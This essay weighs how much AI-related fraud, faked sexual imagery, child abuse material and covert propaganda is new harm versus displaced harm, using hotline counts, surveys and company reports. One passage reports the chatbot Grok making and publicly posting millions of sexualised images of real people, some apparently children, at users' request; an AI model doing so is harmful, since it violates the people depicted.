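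Some AI-assisted frauds look new. Criminals can use false voices in online job interviews to get hired and reach a company's private computer network, although the reported losses are small. Victims of "distress" scams, which may involve a cloned relative's voice, reported AI-related losses of just over $5 million in the United States in 2025. AI may matter more by letting criminals reach more people. OpenAI banned a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and messages that staff prompted by hand. A gang that automates its conversations can approach more people than its staff could alone, including people who speak languages the staff don't, and some of those victims would otherwise have lost nothing.

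A large share of AI fraud therefore probably replaced fraud that would have happened anyway, since most of it involved established criminals using AI in existing types of fraud. I'm not very confident in that estimate.

### Faked sexual images of adults

Before AI, people who wanted to humiliate someone could share real private photographs or paste a face onto another body with editing software. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues found that more than one in five had suffered some form of image-based sexual abuse, such as someone sharing or threatening to share their intimate pictures. About 2.2% reported faked or altered images of themselves. The survey predates the easiest AI tools, so it is useful mainly as a baseline from a time when most of the abuse involved real pictures.

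England and Wales will not have a comparable trend for some time. The crime survey's new questions on sexual victimisation cover the sharing of intimate images, but ONS says the results can't be compared with its earlier ones.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and doesn't account for whether the people shown had consented. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature in January.

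Three million images in 11 days is far more than people with editing software could have made. Some users would presumably have used a "nudify" app instead, so some of the images were displaced from other AI tools. But many users must have made them because Grok was free and already in front of them. Grok also posted its images where the woman pictured and her followers could see them, whereas an image from an app may never leave the user's phone. Comparing use of other apps before and after xAI restricted the tool would have shown how much of the demand moved to them.

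AI now lets people with no skill and no access to a woman's private files make sexual images of her, even if she has never taken an intimate photograph. This suggests new harm, but how much of it is new depends on how one defines the harm. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague might otherwise have sent her abusive messages, so if the harm is harassment, part of it is displaced, though the new form is probably more damaging. If the harm is the circulation of sexual images against a person's will, little of it would have happened otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues already judged the marginal risk of such images considerable in early 2024.

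### Images made by and of schoolchildren

Pupils shared real nude pictures of classmates long before they could fake them. To get one, someone had to persuade, pressure or trick the classmate into taking it, or find one she had sent to somebody else. Faking one requires only an ordinary photograph from social media or a class trip.

In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, 6% said someone had made a faked nude of them and 2% said they had made one of somebody else. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. These surveys show that there are many victims, but not how many of them would otherwise have been abused with real images, or whether abuse with real images has fallen.

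The Report Remove service, which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Childline run in Britain, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. ESCB, a child-safeguarding board in Essex, relays figures showing that the service received 420 reports of suspected faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Reports of sextortion also passed their 2025 total within six months, according to a headline carried with IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Both kinds of report may have risen because more children have heard of the service. Alternatively, both kinds of abuse may be growing, perhaps because blackmailers use fakes as well as real pictures.

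The increase in sextortion is evidence against the idea that fakes are simply replacing real images. If they were, reports involving real images should be falling, unless greater awareness is hiding the fall. I think displaced harm makes up a small share of cases among schoolchildren, mainly because a child who had never sent anyone a picture was previously hard to target in this way.

### Child abuse material and the hotline counts

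The IWF searches for child abuse material online and has it removed. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,440 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That is a rise of 26,362%, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that the first AI videos analysts saw, in early 2024, were altered versions of existing adult pornography.

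The total including still images increased far less than videos alone. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in the previous year. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. In 2025, 3,440 were videos, which leaves about 4,600 stills. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, AI stills fell by about a third while videos rose sharply, so some of the rise in videos may come from offenders switching from AI stills to AI videos. The videos are likely to be worse than the stills, since 2,230 of the 3,440 fell into the most extreme legal category.

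Confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds rose by 7%, from 291,730 to 312,030, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). One report may cover many images, so dividing the number of AI images by the number of reports would be misleading, but the 7% rise still gives some sense of proportion.

These counts include only the material analysts found, so they depend on both how much exists and what share of it analysts find. Suppose, with invented figures, that the amount of material grows by 20% and better searching raises the share found from 10% to 15%. The count then rises by 80% (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8), but it would have risen by only 20% without the better searching. As AI images become more realistic, analysts may also mistake some of them for photographs, which would make the AI count too low and the count of real abuse too high.

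In the United States, companies report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on, so the 22-fold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 doesn't show that AI abuse rose by the same amount.

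Amazon scanned the data it had collected for training AI models and reported matches with a database of known images of real victims, according to Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford's law school. None of its 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. Amazon also set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which it says produces many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026). Existing images on old web pages were therefore counted as "AI-related" reports when a company first looked for them.

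Without Amazon's reports, the number rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2025. The remaining 400,000 reports cover several different things. More than 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed AI abuse material, more than 30,000 concerned attempts to make it, and 12,000 more involved training data. The reports of making or trying to make the material are the most relevant to new harm, but their number also depends on how hard each AI company looks for it.

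The total number of CyberTipline reports shows little sign of a surge. NCMEC recorded more than 20 million reports in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025, or about 20.2 million in 2025 without Amazon's. But most reports in 2024 came from Meta's platforms, so a change in one company's methods could hide a real change in abuse.

The number of new victims is also uncertain. The IWF's videos often show real, recognisable children. Offenders had already abused some of them on camera, and AI adds new images to that earlier crime. Other offenders start from an innocent photograph, which creates a new victim. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that its figures don't necessarily represent separate children, because some creators make large sets showing the same child. Some harm might fall if offenders made wholly invented images instead of seeking out real abuse, but I know of no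 evidence that this is happening, and the IWF's rising total doesn't support it.

### Propaganda before and after AI

Covert propaganda was plentiful before chatbots. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, when about 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Researchers still disagree about how much effect that had. In other campaigns, people posted the same message repeatedly from many accounts, according to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*.

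No figure measures the total harm from influence campaigns. Such a figure would have to combine how many people saw the propaganda, through any channel, with how much it changed what they believed or did. Platforms and AI companies mostly publish the number of operations they caught, and OpenAI's bans cover only what its own staff can detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more operators appear to be using several companies' models, so any one company sees only part of their work.

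*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence because it compares one operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly was a fake American news site in a Russian campaign. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles word for word from other outlets, such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators left traces of their instructions in the published text.

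The researchers collected 22,889 articles published between April and November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active earlier period. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers left those months out of the comparison to avoid exaggerating the effect. The site also covered a wider range of topics after the switch.

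To test persuasion, researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

AI apparently let the operators publish more without losing quality. But there was no comparison site, and the researchers can't rule out that something else changed in the operation, such as its budget. They also measured persuasion per reader, not the number of readers. With 2.4 times as many articles, exposure would have grown 2.4-fold if each article drew as many readers as before, but would not have changed if the same people visited the site and read no more than before.

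DC Weekly existed to make a dozen or so carefully invented stories look like news, and the articles that AI rewrote were also mostly a backdrop for them. One of the invented stories claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. A fuller, more varied site may have made the story more believable, but the number of articles doesn't measure that effect.

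### The operations OpenAI banned in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials.

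Most of the harm from AI influence campaigns looks like displaced harm. OpenAI itself found the operations strikingly similar to those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors and that fakes were a minority of the workload. They also took credit for events they had not caused, so anyone who judged the campaign by its own reports would have overestimated its effect.

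Darren Linvill, a propaganda researcher who co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that using ChatGPT also exposed the operation. AI can therefore raise the number of known campaigns even if the total stays the same, because operators now do some of their work where an American company can see it.

The Iranian case is more plausibly new. Its operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, using ChatGPT to polish the prose and draft pitches to editors. Linvill thinks this would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

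An incident database would record both campaigns without separating out the part that AI made possible. OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) covers a different Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August. The entry bases its classification on the use of ChatGPT to generate content, though OpenAI thought the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. Counting such entries measures how often AI is found in propaganda.

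### Whether demand limits the damage

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. Most people see little misinformation, and those who want it can already find more than they can read, so making it easier to produce mostly adds material that few people will see. They also thought that better quality would matter little, since propagandists could already write convincingly, and that personal targeting has modest effects.

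The Iranian comments that nobody liked fit this argument well, but the articles fit it badly. People who read them in an established magazine were not looking for Iranian propaganda and had no reason to suspect it. The articles reached these readers through an editor's trust rather than the demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier emphasize. OpenAI found more generally that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

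Critics can also point to a 2026 warning in *Science* by Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues that coordinated groups of AI agents could pose as ordinary users and make a fringe opinion look widely held. This could affect people who don't want misinformation, because they would only have to notice what other users seem to think, but it remains mostly a forecast. They can also cite a 2025 study in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI conversation on nearly 77,000 British participants and found it considerably more persuasive than a written message. This weakens the claim that quality hardly matters, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a propagandist would first have to find people willing to do that.

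Cheaper production may also bring in new perpetrators. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI lowers the cost enough for many more firms to sell influence services. If he is right, much of the harm established state operators do with AI could replace harm they would have done anyway, while newcomers add to the total. On the evidence so far, I side mostly with Simon, Altay and Mercier about mass-produced posts, and with their critics about material that gets past an editor.

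### How much of each harm is displaced

New harm can be large even when most of the harm is displaced. If nine-tenths of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 were displaced, the remaining tenth would still be $89 million, not counting losses among victims who never noticed the AI. The estimates below are judgements, and the first and third could easily change.

| Misuse | Likely displacement share | Main evidence | Measurement that would help most |
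|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | High | The main types of fraud existed already, and total losses show no clear break from their earlier trend | Yearly losses by type of fraud, after refunds, from a survey of victims |
| Sexual imagery | Low for faked images of real adults and schoolchildren, unknown for child abuse material | Perpetrators no longer need a real intimate picture or any skill, but hotline counts mix new material with better detection | A yearly survey that asks the same questions about real and faked images |
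| Influence campaigns | High for the state operations caught so far, unknown overall | Similar operations ran before AI, and one site published more after adopting it without becoming more persuasive | The number of people who see covert propaganda each year, whether or not AI helped to make it |
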